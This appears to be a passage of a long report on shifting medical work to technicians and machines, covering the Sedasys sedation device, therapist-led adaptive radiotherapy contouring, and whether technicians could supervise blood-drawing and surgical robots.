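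The FDA required two follow-up studies and said their results would determine whether the on-site rule could be dropped. Both mainly tested the people using the machine rather than its dosing.

The first was to enrol 866 patients and record what staff did every time an oxygen alarm sounded. At a yellow alarm they had to assess the patient at once, and at a red alarm they had to give the right treatment. A committee would examine any apparent failure to respond, and if it confirmed even one, the restriction might have to stay.

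The second was to follow 7,430 patients in routine practice and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to manage a patient's airway because the endoscopy team could not. The sample size was meant to give 99% confidence that such rescues happened in no more than one case per 1,000. The study would fail if there was a second rescue, or if an investigation found that poor training had caused the first.

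These were demanding tests, and they came much closer than average oxygen levels to measuring whether an endoscopy team can do without an anaesthetist. A team can if it notices trouble and deals with it, however often it occurs. One weakness of the second study is that having an anaesthetist down the corridor can affect the count. A nervous team might call for help it didn't need, or the anaesthetist might step in early, and either would make the team look less capable than it was.

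FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated. The alarm study had enrolled 51 of a planned 866 patients, all at one location, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*. Virginia Mason hospital in Seattle used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures, more than the second study needed, but that count doesn't show how often an anaesthetist was needed urgently.

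### Why Ethicon gave up

Ethicon announced the end of Sedasys in March 2016, less than a year into a limited launch at four hospitals. It said it wanted to concentrate on faster-growing products and denied that safety had played a part. Sedasys had been through a serious recall the year before, but according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, this was because disinfectants not recommended in the instructions had damaged the control unit's plastic.

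Sales were poor. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* had put the potential American market at 15 million procedures. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys*, the fullest account of the failure, cites an insider who told the Wall Street Journal that interest never met expectations. Johnson & Johnson was also restructuring its device business and cutting jobs, which was a bad time for a product to be selling slowly. It is harder to explain why hospitals did not want the machine.

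A hospital that bought Sedasys did not necessarily get the savings, even though the machine cost $150 to $200 per case and an anaesthesia provider cost $600 to $2,000. Insurers typically paid the endoscopist and the hospital a single bundled sum for the procedure, equipment and drugs, while an anaesthetist who gave the sedation billed separately. Replacing the anaesthetist with Sedasys therefore saved the insurer a fee, but the hospital had to pay for the disposable parts out of the bundled sum, on top of buying a machine that could cost $200,000.

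Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every colonoscopy patient who met the criteria, then cut back to patients who were hard to sedate in the usual way. Its head of gastroenterology, Michael Volk, attributed this to the cost of the disposables and the longer set-up time, and thought others might start using the machine if Medicare paid for sedation separately. A university hospital has anaesthetists in the building anyway, so the on-site rule can hardly have been its main problem.

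The rule would have mattered more to endoscopy centres that had no anaesthesia staff and stood to gain most from the machine. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist who ran anaesthesia services for a hospital group in South Carolina, told AORN that some units wanted to use the machine in place of an anaesthesia provider, which the approval did not allow. He suspected that fear of lawsuits put others off. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, found the rule unclear. The FDA specified in its summary that the anaesthesia provider must be on site, but not how many minutes away they could be or whether they could be in the middle of another patient's operation.

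Limits on which patients could use the machine narrowed the market further. Carl Noback, medical director of an anaesthesia company, pointed out that many people who come for endoscopy would have been too ill to qualify. Others may have needed more sedation than the machine was meant to give. In *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) argued that endoscopy often requires deep sedation, and that a device intended to cut anaesthesia costs might raise them.

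Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) blames the slow uptake of Sedasys partly on a campaign by the American Society of Anesthesiologists. The society opposed the machine at first and supported the FDA's refusal to approve it in 2010. Its objections included a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. The society's members also stood to lose fees, but the objection about loss of consciousness was sound whatever the motive, and the FDA reached a similar view from Ethicon's own trial data.

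Anaesthetists were also divided over the machine. Steven Shafer, a Stanford anaesthetist, chaired the panel that guided its development (KevinMD, 2013). Another anaesthetist, Talmage Egan, wrote favourably about it as a "disruptive innovation" in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*, and disclosed a financial interest. After the approval, the society set up a committee to review the restrictions and later published advice on introducing such machines into practice (*ASA Releases Guidance on Sedation Using SEDASYS System*, Becker's ASC Review). Apfelbaum said the withdrawal was disappointing.

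Payment rules are the best-supported explanation for the withdrawal, because a hospital that was using the machine and liked it for some patients still cut back over cost. Andrew Ross, who headed gastroenterology at Virginia Mason, also said the company had described its decision as purely economic. The on-site rule probably added to the problem by excluding the centres with the most to gain. The opposition may have lost Ethicon time and goodwill, but nobody has shown how much it reduced sales. The withdrawal does not show that the machine was unsafe or that the restriction was needless, and the studies that could have settled either question stopped when Ethicon closed the business.

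### Automated sedation in 2026

No direct successor has reached the American market. Innolitics' *PDR · Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*, which mirrors FDA records, showed Sedasys as the only device in its category in June 2026, with a code indicating that its approval had been withdrawn. The applicant is now Scott Laboratories, in which Egan had disclosed a stake. A newer machine could in principle be listed in another category.

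Researchers have also worked on closed-loop systems, which raise as well as lower the dose in response to a measured effect. The measure is often the bispectral index, a score calculated from brain waves. A French pilot study listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Postoperative Sedation After Cardiac Surgery (SEDCAR)*, used the index to control doses of propofol and the opioid remifentanil in patients recovering from heart surgery. It enrolled 19 patients before it was stopped.

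Automated dosing is in one way safer for people who have just had heart surgery than for patients in an endoscopy room, because they usually still have a breathing tube and a ventilator. A dose that stops their breathing is therefore not in itself an emergency. The same is true of many operations under general anaesthesia. Although a closed-loop pump can take over much of the dosing, an anaesthetist or intensive care team still has to be there to place and remove the tube and to deal with bleeding or a failing heart.

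The FDA cared so much about the airway skills of the nurse and endoscopist because an endoscopy patient has no breathing tube. The agency noted in 2013 that the training course was not specific to Sedasys and could be used for any later machine of the same kind. A company that tried again could therefore start with that course, but would still have to find out how often people who had taken it needed an anaesthetist's help.

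## How did radiation therapists take over daily contouring from oncologists?

Radiotherapy seldom causes the kind of sudden emergency that kept an anaesthetist near the Sedasys machine. But if the treatment plan changes each day, a patient may still need a specialist at every session to judge where the tumour ends and healthy tissue begins. That specialist is the radiation oncologist, the doctor who prescribes the treatment. At some hospitals, radiation therapists have taken over much of this work. Radiation therapists, known in Britain as therapeutic radiographers, position patients and run the treatment machine, so they are technicians in the sense used here.

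### Redrawing the target with the patient on the table

Before conventional radiotherapy, an oncologist outlines the region to be treated and the nearby organs on a planning scan, a task called contouring. Staff then use a single plan for the whole course, often 5 or 20 sessions for prostate cancer. They line the patient up carefully each day, but that can't correct for a fuller bladder or a loop of bowel that has changed shape. Online adaptive radiotherapy deals with such changes by making a new plan during the session. Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, describe the steps at the Charité hospital in Berlin:

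1. A therapist positions the patient and takes a cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan made by the treatment machine itself.
2. AI outlines organs such as the bladder and rectum, and a therapist corrects the outlines.
3. The software uses those organs to propose an outline of the target, the region that should get the full dose. An oncologist checks and corrects it.
4. The software calculates a new plan and also works out what the original plan would do to today's anatomy. The team chooses between them. In Berlin it chose the new plan 95% of the time.
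5. A separate program recalculates the dose as a check, and an oncologist and a physicist approve the plan.
6. A second scan shows whether anything has moved, and treatment begins.

The patient typically spent 24 minutes in the room. Machines with a built-in MRI scanner, called MR-linacs, show soft tissue better but take about 45 minutes.

Software can draft the outlines in two ways. The older method, image matching, shifts or stretches an earlier scan to fit today's, and the earlier outlines move with it. The other method uses AI to outline the organs directly from today's scan. The Berlin machine, Ethos, can use AI for the organs and image matching for the target.

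Either way, a person has to correct the draft, and at first this had to be an oncologist. The target outline determines where the high dose goes, and the margin for error is small. At the Royal Marsden hospital in London, the high-dose region extends only 3 mm beyond the target. An oncologist can draw the outlines for a conventional plan days beforehand, but in an adaptive plan someone has to correct them in a few minutes while the patient lies still. In the service described in *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, a therapist starts the AI and calls the doctor to the console by radio. Waiting for the doctor gives the treated area more time to move. In Berlin, each extra minute between the two scans raised the odds of visible movement there by about 10%.

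### How Toronto trained its therapists

The Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto had let therapists assess daily alignment scans on their own since 2006. *Practice-based training strategy for therapist-driven prostate MR-Linac adaptive radiotherapy* (Li, Padayachee and colleagues, 2023) explains how the centre then trained seven of them to correct draft prostate outlines, which came from image matching, not AI.

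After a tutorial, seven therapists each outlined the prostate and nearby organs on scans of 11 past patients, with at most ten minutes per scan. An oncologist rated each outline from 1 to 5. A therapist needed a rating of at least 4 on 90% of the cases to move on, and five failed. Mistakes were common at the top and bottom of the prostate, where its edges are hard to see. The five reviewed their errors one-to-one with an oncologist, outlined five more cases and passed.

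The therapists then worked on real patients with an oncologist supervising. Each had to complete ten sessions, with at least eight patients, in which the oncologist had nothing to correct. Together they did 82 sessions. The oncologist had to step in during seven of these, all early on. Six required only minor directions, and one required major directions because the therapist could not tell where the prostate ended and the rectum began.

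In the last stage, the therapists worked at the machine with a physicist, while an oncologist signed off each plan remotely. Oncologists later reviewed 179 of these sessions, made suggestions for the next session in five cases and judged none unacceptable. This is a good result, but 179 sessions are too few to rule out an occasional unacceptable one. The reviewers also worked at the centre that had trained the therapists, and Li and colleagues acknowledge setting the pass marks arbitrarily.

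A review after treatment can't undo a dose, but it can improve the next session. This gives patients some protection, though less in shorter courses, because one poor outline affects a fifth of the dose in a course of five sessions and a twentieth in a course of 20.

### Two people can agree and both be wrong

Researchers usually compare outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If two people each outline 40 cubic centimetres and their outlines share 36 of them, the score is 72/80, or 0.9.

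The Toronto therapists averaged 0.92 for the prostate in the round that most of them failed. A high score can hide a mistake because it doesn't show where the outlines differ, and a small disagreement next to the rectum may matter much more than the same disagreement elsewhere. The score also depends on size, since a one-millimetre difference is a larger share of a small tumour than of a whole prostate. Researchers therefore often measure the distance between outlines too. *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer contouring* (Adair Smith, Dunlop and colleagues, 2023) found that radiographers' and doctors' outlines at the Royal Marsden had a median Dice score of 0.92 and were typically about 1 mm apart on average, but typically 6.3 mm apart at their furthest point.

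Even perfect agreement would not prove an outline correct, because the reference is another person's drawing and, as Adair Smith and colleagues point out, there is no "ground truth" to check it against. Both people in their study also started from the same software draft, so any error that neither corrected would have counted as agreement. The problem is worse when the oncologist starts from the therapist's finished outline. Adair Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study that used this method and reported scores of 0.98 or more. Some of that extra agreement probably came from doctors leaving small differences uncorrected.

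### What happened to the dose

A better test is whether a plan built on a therapist's outlines would still treat the target as an oncologist drew it. The Royal Marsden study applied this test to 59 plans, all from six prostate patients and based on image-matched drafts. When the researchers laid doctors' outlines over the plans, 51 met dose criteria set in advance. A consultant then reviewed the outlines behind the other eight without knowing which had failed, and found them all clinically acceptable. In most of the eight, the doctor had drawn a larger target than the therapist. After the hospital adopted the new arrangement, it checked 20 more sessions. Eighteen met the criteria, and a doctor judged the other two acceptable.

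It is reassuring that the consultant accepted every plan that failed the dose test, but this also shows how much depends on opinion. Either the test was too strict or the consultant was too lenient, and the study can't show which.

*Feasibility of Therapist-Driven MR-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Oligometastatic Disease* (Moreira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a fairer reference, a consensus of five oncologists' outlines. These oncologists and five therapists, all in Toronto, outlined the same nine tumours on old scans from eight patients whose cancer had spread to only a few places, again by correcting image-matched drafts. Measured against the consensus, therapists averaged a Dice score of 0.82 and oncologists 0.85, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison slightly favours the oncologists, because their own outlines went into the consensus. The dose to the target was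 more than 3% off in 2 of the therapists' 45 outlines and 4 of the oncologists' 45.

Oncologists disagree about where to draw the outlines, so therapists can't reasonably be expected to match any one of them exactly. The two studies support only the claim that trained therapists' outlines of selected tumours fall within the range of oncologists' outlines. Neither study measured whether cancers came back or how many patients had side effects.

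### When AI supplies the draft

Therapists in Toronto and London took over daily contouring without AI drafts, so their results are weak evidence about AI. The results do suggest that training and delegation can free oncologists from this work even with older software.

In the Berlin study, which did use AI, Kalinauskaite and colleagues tried three versions of the workflow on 34 prostate patients over 613 sessions. In the first, therapists corrected AI outlines of two organs, image matching then produced the target, and an oncologist had to correct the target in 61% of sessions. This fell to 51% in the second version, where therapists also corrected the outline of the prostate. In the third, therapists also corrected the seminal vesicles (glands behind the prostate) and often the small bowel, and the software built the target by adding fixed margins to the organs. Oncologists then made corrections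 in 11% of sessions.

Therapists had taken over much of the correcting. The AI's prostate outline needed at least a minor correction 82% of the time, and its bowel outline about 90%. Kalinauskaite and colleagues conclude that therapists could have handled 89% of sessions alone. But the team knew which 11% needed correcting only because an oncologist checked every target. The hospital also tried the versions one after another, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

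*Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* (Shirai, Kishi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which therapists led treatment of part of the breast. On this type of machine, AI normally drafts the outlines of the organs, while the target outline is carried over from the planning scan. The therapists' outlines of the tumour bed had a Dice score of 0.96 against versions revised by physicians. This high score is open to the same doubt as before, because the physicians were revising the therapists' work. Physicians spent 12 minutes less on each session.

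AI drafts can also be poor. Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, recorded 66 problems in 400 adaptive sessions during the first year with an Ethos machine in Würzburg, Germany. In 24 cases, the software's proposed target was inadequate, and shifting the old outline into place worked better. Routine checks caught most of the 66 problems before treatment.

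Staff in Würzburg then rated the risks of a workflow run by therapists alone after the first session, with doctors and physicists on call. They judged the overall risk to be about the same as with the full team. The risk they ranked highest was that a doctor filling in for a colleague would not know the patient's case, and they expected this risk to improve the most. Therapists who see the patient every day might know the case better. These are the opinions of at most eight people about a workflow their hospital had never tried, but continuity is an advantage that comparisons of single outlines don't measure.

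### What it saves to take the oncologist away

Williams, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Practice development perspective of RTT contouring in online adaptive radiotherapy*, estimated the savings at the Royal Marsden. They timed the steps of treatment and built a computer simulation of 58 prostate patients, the number eligible in one year. An oncologist cost £148 an hour, and a radiographer or physicist £67. In the radiographers' version of the simulation, an oncologist did the outlining only at the first session.

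| | 20 sessions | 5 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost per patient, oncologist outlining | £4,895 | £1,469 |
| Staff cost per patient, radiographer outlining | £3,028 | £1,047 |
| Saving per patient | £1,867 | £421 |
| Oncologist hours for 58 patients, oncologist outlining | 720 | 209 |
| Oncologist hours for 58 patients, radiographer outlining | 35 | 42 |

The paper does not say where the drafts came from, but Adair Smith and colleagues studied the same service, and it used image matching. The saving therefore seems to come from the change of staff rather than from AI. It will also shrink as hospitals move to shorter courses, partly because an oncologist who attends only the first session still attends one session in five.

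The estimate leaves out the time training takes. Supervised sessions may add little, since an oncologist would have been there anyway, but therapists and oncologists also need time for practice cases and reviews. The estimate also overstates the hours saved at hospitals where oncologists can work remotely. The saving for 20-session courses falls from 685 hours to 460 if only the time the oncologist was actively working is counted.

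Williams and colleagues also estimate that the machine could be open for two and a half times as many hours. That estimate depends on local rotas, because urology oncologists were available for only 16 appointments a week. After allowing for other cancers treated on the same machine, the change might make room for 33 more prostate patients a year with 20 sessions each, or 132 with five. The benefit to those patients is uncertain. Shirai and colleagues found that most clinical studies of adaptive treatment on cone-beam CT machines were small, single-centre and not randomised. In one retrospective comparison, however, prostate patients had less than half the odds of short-term bowel side effects with daily adaptation.

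### The first American post

In 2022 Washington University in St Louis hired the first advanced practice radiation therapist in the United States to specialise in online adaptive contouring. Robbie Beckert, who holds such a post there, reports the results in *Best RTT Paper Award* (2025), published by ESTRO, the European society for radiotherapy. Over two years the therapist did the contouring for 339 sessions and seven physicians did it for 191. The therapist was ten minutes faster on average. Beckert estimates that contouring for a year's 692 sessions would cost $5,605 to $12,276 with advanced practice therapists and $23,224 to $50,855 with oncologists.

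The patients received high doses in a few sessions, so accuracy mattered a great deal, but the comparison covers only time and cost. One person who does a task all the time will often be faster than seven who take turns, whatever their profession. The gap would also widen if the physicians took the harder cases. The programme used cone-beam CT, for which AI commonly drafts the organ contours, but Beckert doesn't specify where the drafts came from.

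### What oncologists kept

Therapists took over the daily correction of the target outline. The oncologist still decides whether to treat, prescribes the dose and draws the original outline. In Toronto, the oncologist also attends the first session, in case the patient's anatomy has changed since the planning scan, and signs later plans remotely. The team can pause a session and call the oncologist to the machine. At the Royal Marsden, medical physicists approve the daily plans.

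Therapists who take over contouring have to know when to call an oncologist, so the programme described in *Introduction of radiation therapist‐led adaptive treatments on a 1.5 T MR‐Linac* teaches them a decision tree for this. Trainees prepare 20 plans from old scans for an oncologist to review, then complete ten under supervision. The Toronto team stopped routinely reviewing sessions once the therapists had shown they were competent, but still recommends random audits and at least ten adaptive sessions per therapist every six months. Regular practice may matter even more with AI, since people who only correct its drafts could lose the skill of drawing contours themselves.

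### Which tumours, and which countries

Therapist-led contouring is most established for the prostate. The Royal Marsden has also tested it for the bladder. *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer target volume contouring* (Williams, Mohajer and colleagues, 2025) found excellent agreement between therapists and oncologists there, and describes checking automatic outlines as a skill for the future. Toronto's work on cancers that have spread excludes the liver and pancreas, where the target can vary a lot between sessions. About 65% of the patients on its MR-linac whose cancer has spread would qualify, and an oncologist decides which ones.

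Even when a type of tumour is suitable for therapist-led contouring, some patients still need a doctor. The Royal Marsden left one man out of its prostate study because the borders between his bowel, rectum and seminal vesicles were so hard to see that a doctor came to every session. In breast cancer, Shirai and colleagues report that software still carries over the outlines of some lymph nodes so inaccurately that a physician must do a final check. A lung cancer protocol, *Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy*, is stricter. Physicists may lead most sessions, but only an attending physician may redraw the target, and a physician trained in adaptive treatment must always be on site.

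The law can prevent therapists from taking over contouring, however good they are. *Online adaptive radiotherapy* (Shepherd, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and several European countries have rules that make it easier to delegate outlining and plan approval to therapists. It adds that legislation in other places, which it doesn't name, limits what therapists may do and reserves adaptive decisions for doctors or physicists. Britain's rules on medical radiation require a human to sign every X-ray report, but they allow a radiographer to be responsible for the outlines in an adaptive session.

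## Could a technician supervise a robot that punctures or operates?

A radiation therapist who is unsure about an outline can pause the session and call an oncologist. Pausing is less useful once a robot has put a needle or a blade into someone, because the patient may keep bleeding after the robot stops. Whether a technician could supervise such a robot therefore depends largely on what the supervisor would have to do after it stops. That might mean pressing on the arm and trying again by hand if the robot was drawing blood, or opening the abdomen to find a torn vessel if it was removing a gallbladder.

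### Six levels of autonomy

In *Medical robotics* (2017), Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed a scale for how much a robot does by itself, similar to the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows the user's commands, perhaps scaling down hand movements | Directs every movement |
| 1: robot assistance | Gives mechanical guidance, such as keeping a tool within set limits | Keeps continuous control |
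| 2: task autonomy | Performs one task, such as a row of stitches | Says where the stitches go, watches, and intervenes if necessary |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes ways of doing a task, then does it without close oversight | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates, like a surgeon in training | Supervises, as a qualified doctor |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing |

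Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a version of this scale to 49 robots with FDA clearances between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Their version has no level 0, so their level 1 includes robots such as the da Vinci, which moves only when a surgeon moves its controls. Of the three at level 3, one mills bone for knee and hip surgery, one takes samples from the prostate, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

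Researchers disagree about the upper levels. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has set it up. That seems too high by Yang's definition, since a laser carrying out a surgeon's settings makes no medical decisions.

A robot's exact level matters little for staffing, because the scale measures how much the robot decides, not how badly it can hurt someone. A robot that harvests hair is at the same level as one that cuts into a thigh bone. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. The scale also doesn't help much in choosing a supervisor, because it is largely based on the assumption that the supervisor is a doctor.

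### Drawing blood

In August 2026 the FDA authorised Aletta, the first standalone robot that can draw blood from a patient's arm without an operator's hands on it. Aletta finds a starting point with near-infrared light, looks for a vein with ultrasound, and uses Doppler to check that the vessel isn't an artery. It then applies the tourniquet, inserts the needle, changes the tubes and puts on a bandage. Nobody has to approve the vein before the needle goes in, so the robot is autonomous in the sense used here. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops.

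The authorisation covers adult outpatients. A trained phlebotomist must start each session, stay available and check the tubes, but may oversee up to three machines at once.

The main published evidence is ADOPT, a trial at three Dutch outpatient departments in 2025. According to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), the robot looked for a vein in 1,743 patients and found none suitable in 110. It succeeded at the first attempt in 94.5% of the other 1,633, compared with published figures of 93% to 97% for trained American phlebotomists. Counting the patients it turned away as failures lowers its success rate to 88.5%. The 94.5% rate is the relevant one for a patient whom the robot is about to puncture, but the 88.5% rate matters more to a manager because about one patient in nine still needed a person.

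The robot also succeeded on the first attempt in 92.7% of patients who said their veins were difficult, compared with a typical 75% to 85% by hand. This comparison favors the robot because its success rate excludes people in whom it could find no vein. ADOPT had no group of patients whose blood was drawn by hand, and industry funded it.

Complications occurred in 0.6% of draws. All were mild, and most were vasovagal reactions, in which the patient faints or feels faint. If a serious injury affected one patient in 1,000, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none occurred in the trial. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot*, a study of a Chinese machine, reports a similar success rate of 94.3% in 5,966 patients. That figure excludes 164 people with tattoos or scars on their arms and 50 others whom the robot rejected.

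These results describe individual draws, so they don't show how well one phlebotomist can supervise three machines. But two patients should rarely need help at once. A draw takes about two and a half minutes, and if 0.6% of patients react badly and their reactions are unrelated, patients at neighbouring machines would need help at the same time in roughly one draw in 10,000. *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (Giesen, 2026) compares the arrangement to supermarket self-checkouts, with a supervisor who reassures patients, helps them with the machine and monitors them. Giesen led the trial and is chief medical officer of Vitestro, which makes Aletta.

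Aletta is a real example of a technician, in this case a phlebotomist, supervising several robots that puncture people. But the phlebotomist could do the whole job by hand, so the authorisation isn't evidence that someone less skilled than the usual operator could supervise the machine. Phlebotomists will also need their skill most for the patients the robot turns away, who presumably have the hardest veins. Giesen expects departments to keep drawing some blood by hand, which should help phlebotomists stay in practice.

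### A robot that clips and cuts

SRT-H, developed mainly at Johns Hopkins University, performs a 17-step part of gallbladder removal. It places clips on the duct and the artery attached to the gallbladder and cuts between them. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025, *SRT-H*) tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which had been used in its training. It completed the steps on all eight without anyone intervening in its movements.

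The system has two parts. One uses the camera images to choose an instruction in ordinary language, such as to move the left gripper closer, and the other turns that instruction into movements. Both learned from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 other pig gallbladders, according to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations, the demonstrator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example by missing a grip, and then showed it how to recover.

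This training helped the system recover from mistakes. In one case the clip applier moved to clip both tubes at once, and the system corrected itself to clip only one. It also recovered after overshooting a target and after failing to grasp the gallbladder. A robot must be able to recover because small error rates add up over a long procedure. If it got each of 17 steps right 99% of the time and could not correct itself, it would finish all 17 only 84% of the time.

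Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A robot that failed in one operation out of four would still have a 10% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The test was also much easier than an operation on a patient. A gallbladder on a bench doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, and SRT-H did not have to get into the abdomen or free the gallbladder from the liver. The robot still performed well when the researchers used red dye to imitate blood, although it had never trained on such images, but the dye didn't keep flowing as blood does until someone closes the vessel.

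Other robots have operated on living animals. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot called STAR that stitched together pieces of bowel in living pigs, four of them according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review. More recently, the company Shanghai MedBot reported an autonomous operation on a live pig. Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* treats this as proof that a robot can handle blood flow and movement, but adds that the company's system is not approved for use in people and needs more safety testing. These experiments weaken the argument that robots cannot operate on living tissue, but they involved too few animals to show how often something would go wrong.

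### What robots do to patients in late 2026

Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, Nordqvist reported in September 2026 (*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in human patients.

Some machines cut living people without a surgeon guiding the tool, but they follow a plan that a surgeon has approved. The AquaBeam robot removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. TSolution One mills bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool. Lasers reshape the front of the eye. Bone and the eye suit automation because they can be held still, so the plan remains correct while the machine works, whereas abdominal organs shift when touched.

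Cataract surgery may be next. Surgical Robotics Technology reports that a robot from ForSight Robotics has completed a whole cataract operation on a patient, though its role is to assist the surgeon at every step. A rival robot from Horizon Surgical uses AI to identify the tissues inside the eye and guide its arms. *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, an article from the European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons, says better AI predictions should make the operation safer and allow more automation.

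### Stopping the robot is not a rescue

Gallbladder removal is a routine operation that American surgeons do about 700,000 times a year, usually through small cuts with a camera. If a vessel tears and the surgeon can't control the bleeding through those cuts, the surgeon has to make a large one, find the source and close it, sometimes within minutes. Children's National's *Innovating improved outcomes with robotic gallbladder removal* mentions significant bleeding after the operation in about one patient in 100, which would be about 7,000 Americans a year.

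Someone may have to treat a bleed even when a surgical robot works exactly as designed. In *Robotic infant surgery with 3 mm instruments*, surgeons operated on live piglets with a robot they controlled. They accidentally tore the body's largest vein in one animal and the liver veins in another, and the bleeding ended both procedures. Neither injury was the robot's fault. An autonomous robot might make such slips less often, but it would work just as close to the same vessels.

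Surgery differs from the jobs that technicians have taken over elsewhere mainly in what staff must be able to do when something goes wrong. A nurse who takes a poor ultrasound image can repeat it. The team using Sedasys needed to be able to open an airway, which a short course could at least attempt to teach. Opening an abdomen and stopping a bleed takes years of operating to learn, so no course in monitoring a robot could teach it.

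The rescuer need not be a fully trained surgeon. Where surgeons are very scarce, associate clinicians like those who repaired hernias in Sierra Leone might be able to supervise a robot. But these clinicians can operate themselves, unlike technicians trained only to monitor a robot.

A technician could also watch the robot while a nearby surgeon covered several operating rooms. If one operation in 100 needed the surgeon urgently and the surgeon covered four at once, two or more would need urgent help in about one set of four in 1,700. That figure would be reassuring only if the technician called early enough and the surgeon could take over an operation they hadn't been following. Nobody has tested either assumption, because no autonomous surgical AI is in human trials.

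The case for a technician is much stronger when the worst likely injury is small. Harvesting hair follicles leaves shallow wounds in the scalp, so a technician could plausibly supervise the robot with a doctor in the building. Milling a knee joint requires a surgeon anyway, to open the knee first and close it afterwards.

### A surgeon at the other end of a connection

A hospital could give local staff a robot that a distant surgeon controls, rather than an autonomous one. The surgeon could then operate instead of only advising, at least while the connection works.

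In July 2026 a team at the University of California San Diego reported using humanoid robots in two gallbladder removals on live pigs. In one, a robot operated with a human surgeon assisting. In the other, two robots worked side by side. Surgeons controlled the robots throughout, as Curl (2026) explains under the misleading headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*.

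The robots hold ordinary surgical instruments through adapters. They weigh about 60 pounds, compared with about 1,800 for a specialised surgical system, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. This could make them much easier to install in a small rural hospital. But the team had to recalibrate them several times during surgery, and the operations took much longer than they do with existing surgical robots.

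The measurements only partly support the claim by Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, that the humanoid was just as precise as a specialised robot. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) found that the instrument strayed by 1.3 mm from a straight line, close to the 1 mm or so that surgical robots achieve, but by 10.4 mm when tracing a circle 80 mm across. Yet when 18 people, including 12 with no medical training, used the robots to move rubber rings between pegs, they made about as few errors with the humanoid as with a research version of the da Vinci, probably because they could see where the tip was going and correct for it. Software that operated the same robot alone would also have to track the tip and correct its path.

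Delay is another problem. Liang and colleagues measured 156 milliseconds between the surgeon's hand movement and the robot's, slightly more than the 150 considered desirable in earlier studies. Distance itself adds fairly little, since a signal travels 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds and the image takes about as long to return. Network equipment adds more delay. Surgeons probably find an unpredictable delay harder to adjust to than a constant one. The San Diego team is still working on delay as it explores operating over longer distances.

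A lost connection is worse than a slow one. If the connection fails while an artery is half cut, the local staff have a bleeding patient and a motionless robot, just as they would if an autonomous robot had stopped itself. Remote control supplies the surgeon's judgement and, most of the time, the surgeon's hands, but someone on site must still be able to open the abdomen. A humanoid might one day do that under remote control, since it can hold ordinary tools, but the two pig operations were keyhole surgery and are no evidence that it could.

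As with non-specialist surgeons, the risk of a failed connection is easier to justify where patients would otherwise get no operation.

### Will robots soon outperform surgeons?

Some people expect much more than this, and soon. Liang and colleagues refer to high-profile claims of "superhuman surgeries", and Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, note claims that humanoids will be able to operate within years. In their own experiment, a remotely controlled humanoid only held the camera while a surgeon operated on a corpse's sinuses. They wrote in February 2026 that no humanoid had yet assisted a surgeon through an actual procedure, but by July one had removed a pig's gallbladder under a surgeon's control. That pace is one reason not to dismiss the optimists too quickly.

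The optimists also have some evidence about quality. Saeidi and colleagues found that STAR stitched bowel outside the body more consistently and accurately than expert surgeons, whether the surgeons worked by hand or with a robot. They argue that autonomy could make good surgery less dependent on which surgeon a patient gets. Surgeons share some of these hopes. In *At the cutting edge* (2025), Khanna, Raison and colleagues, a team that includes urologists, link the interest in autonomous robots to hopes for greater precision and fewer errors.

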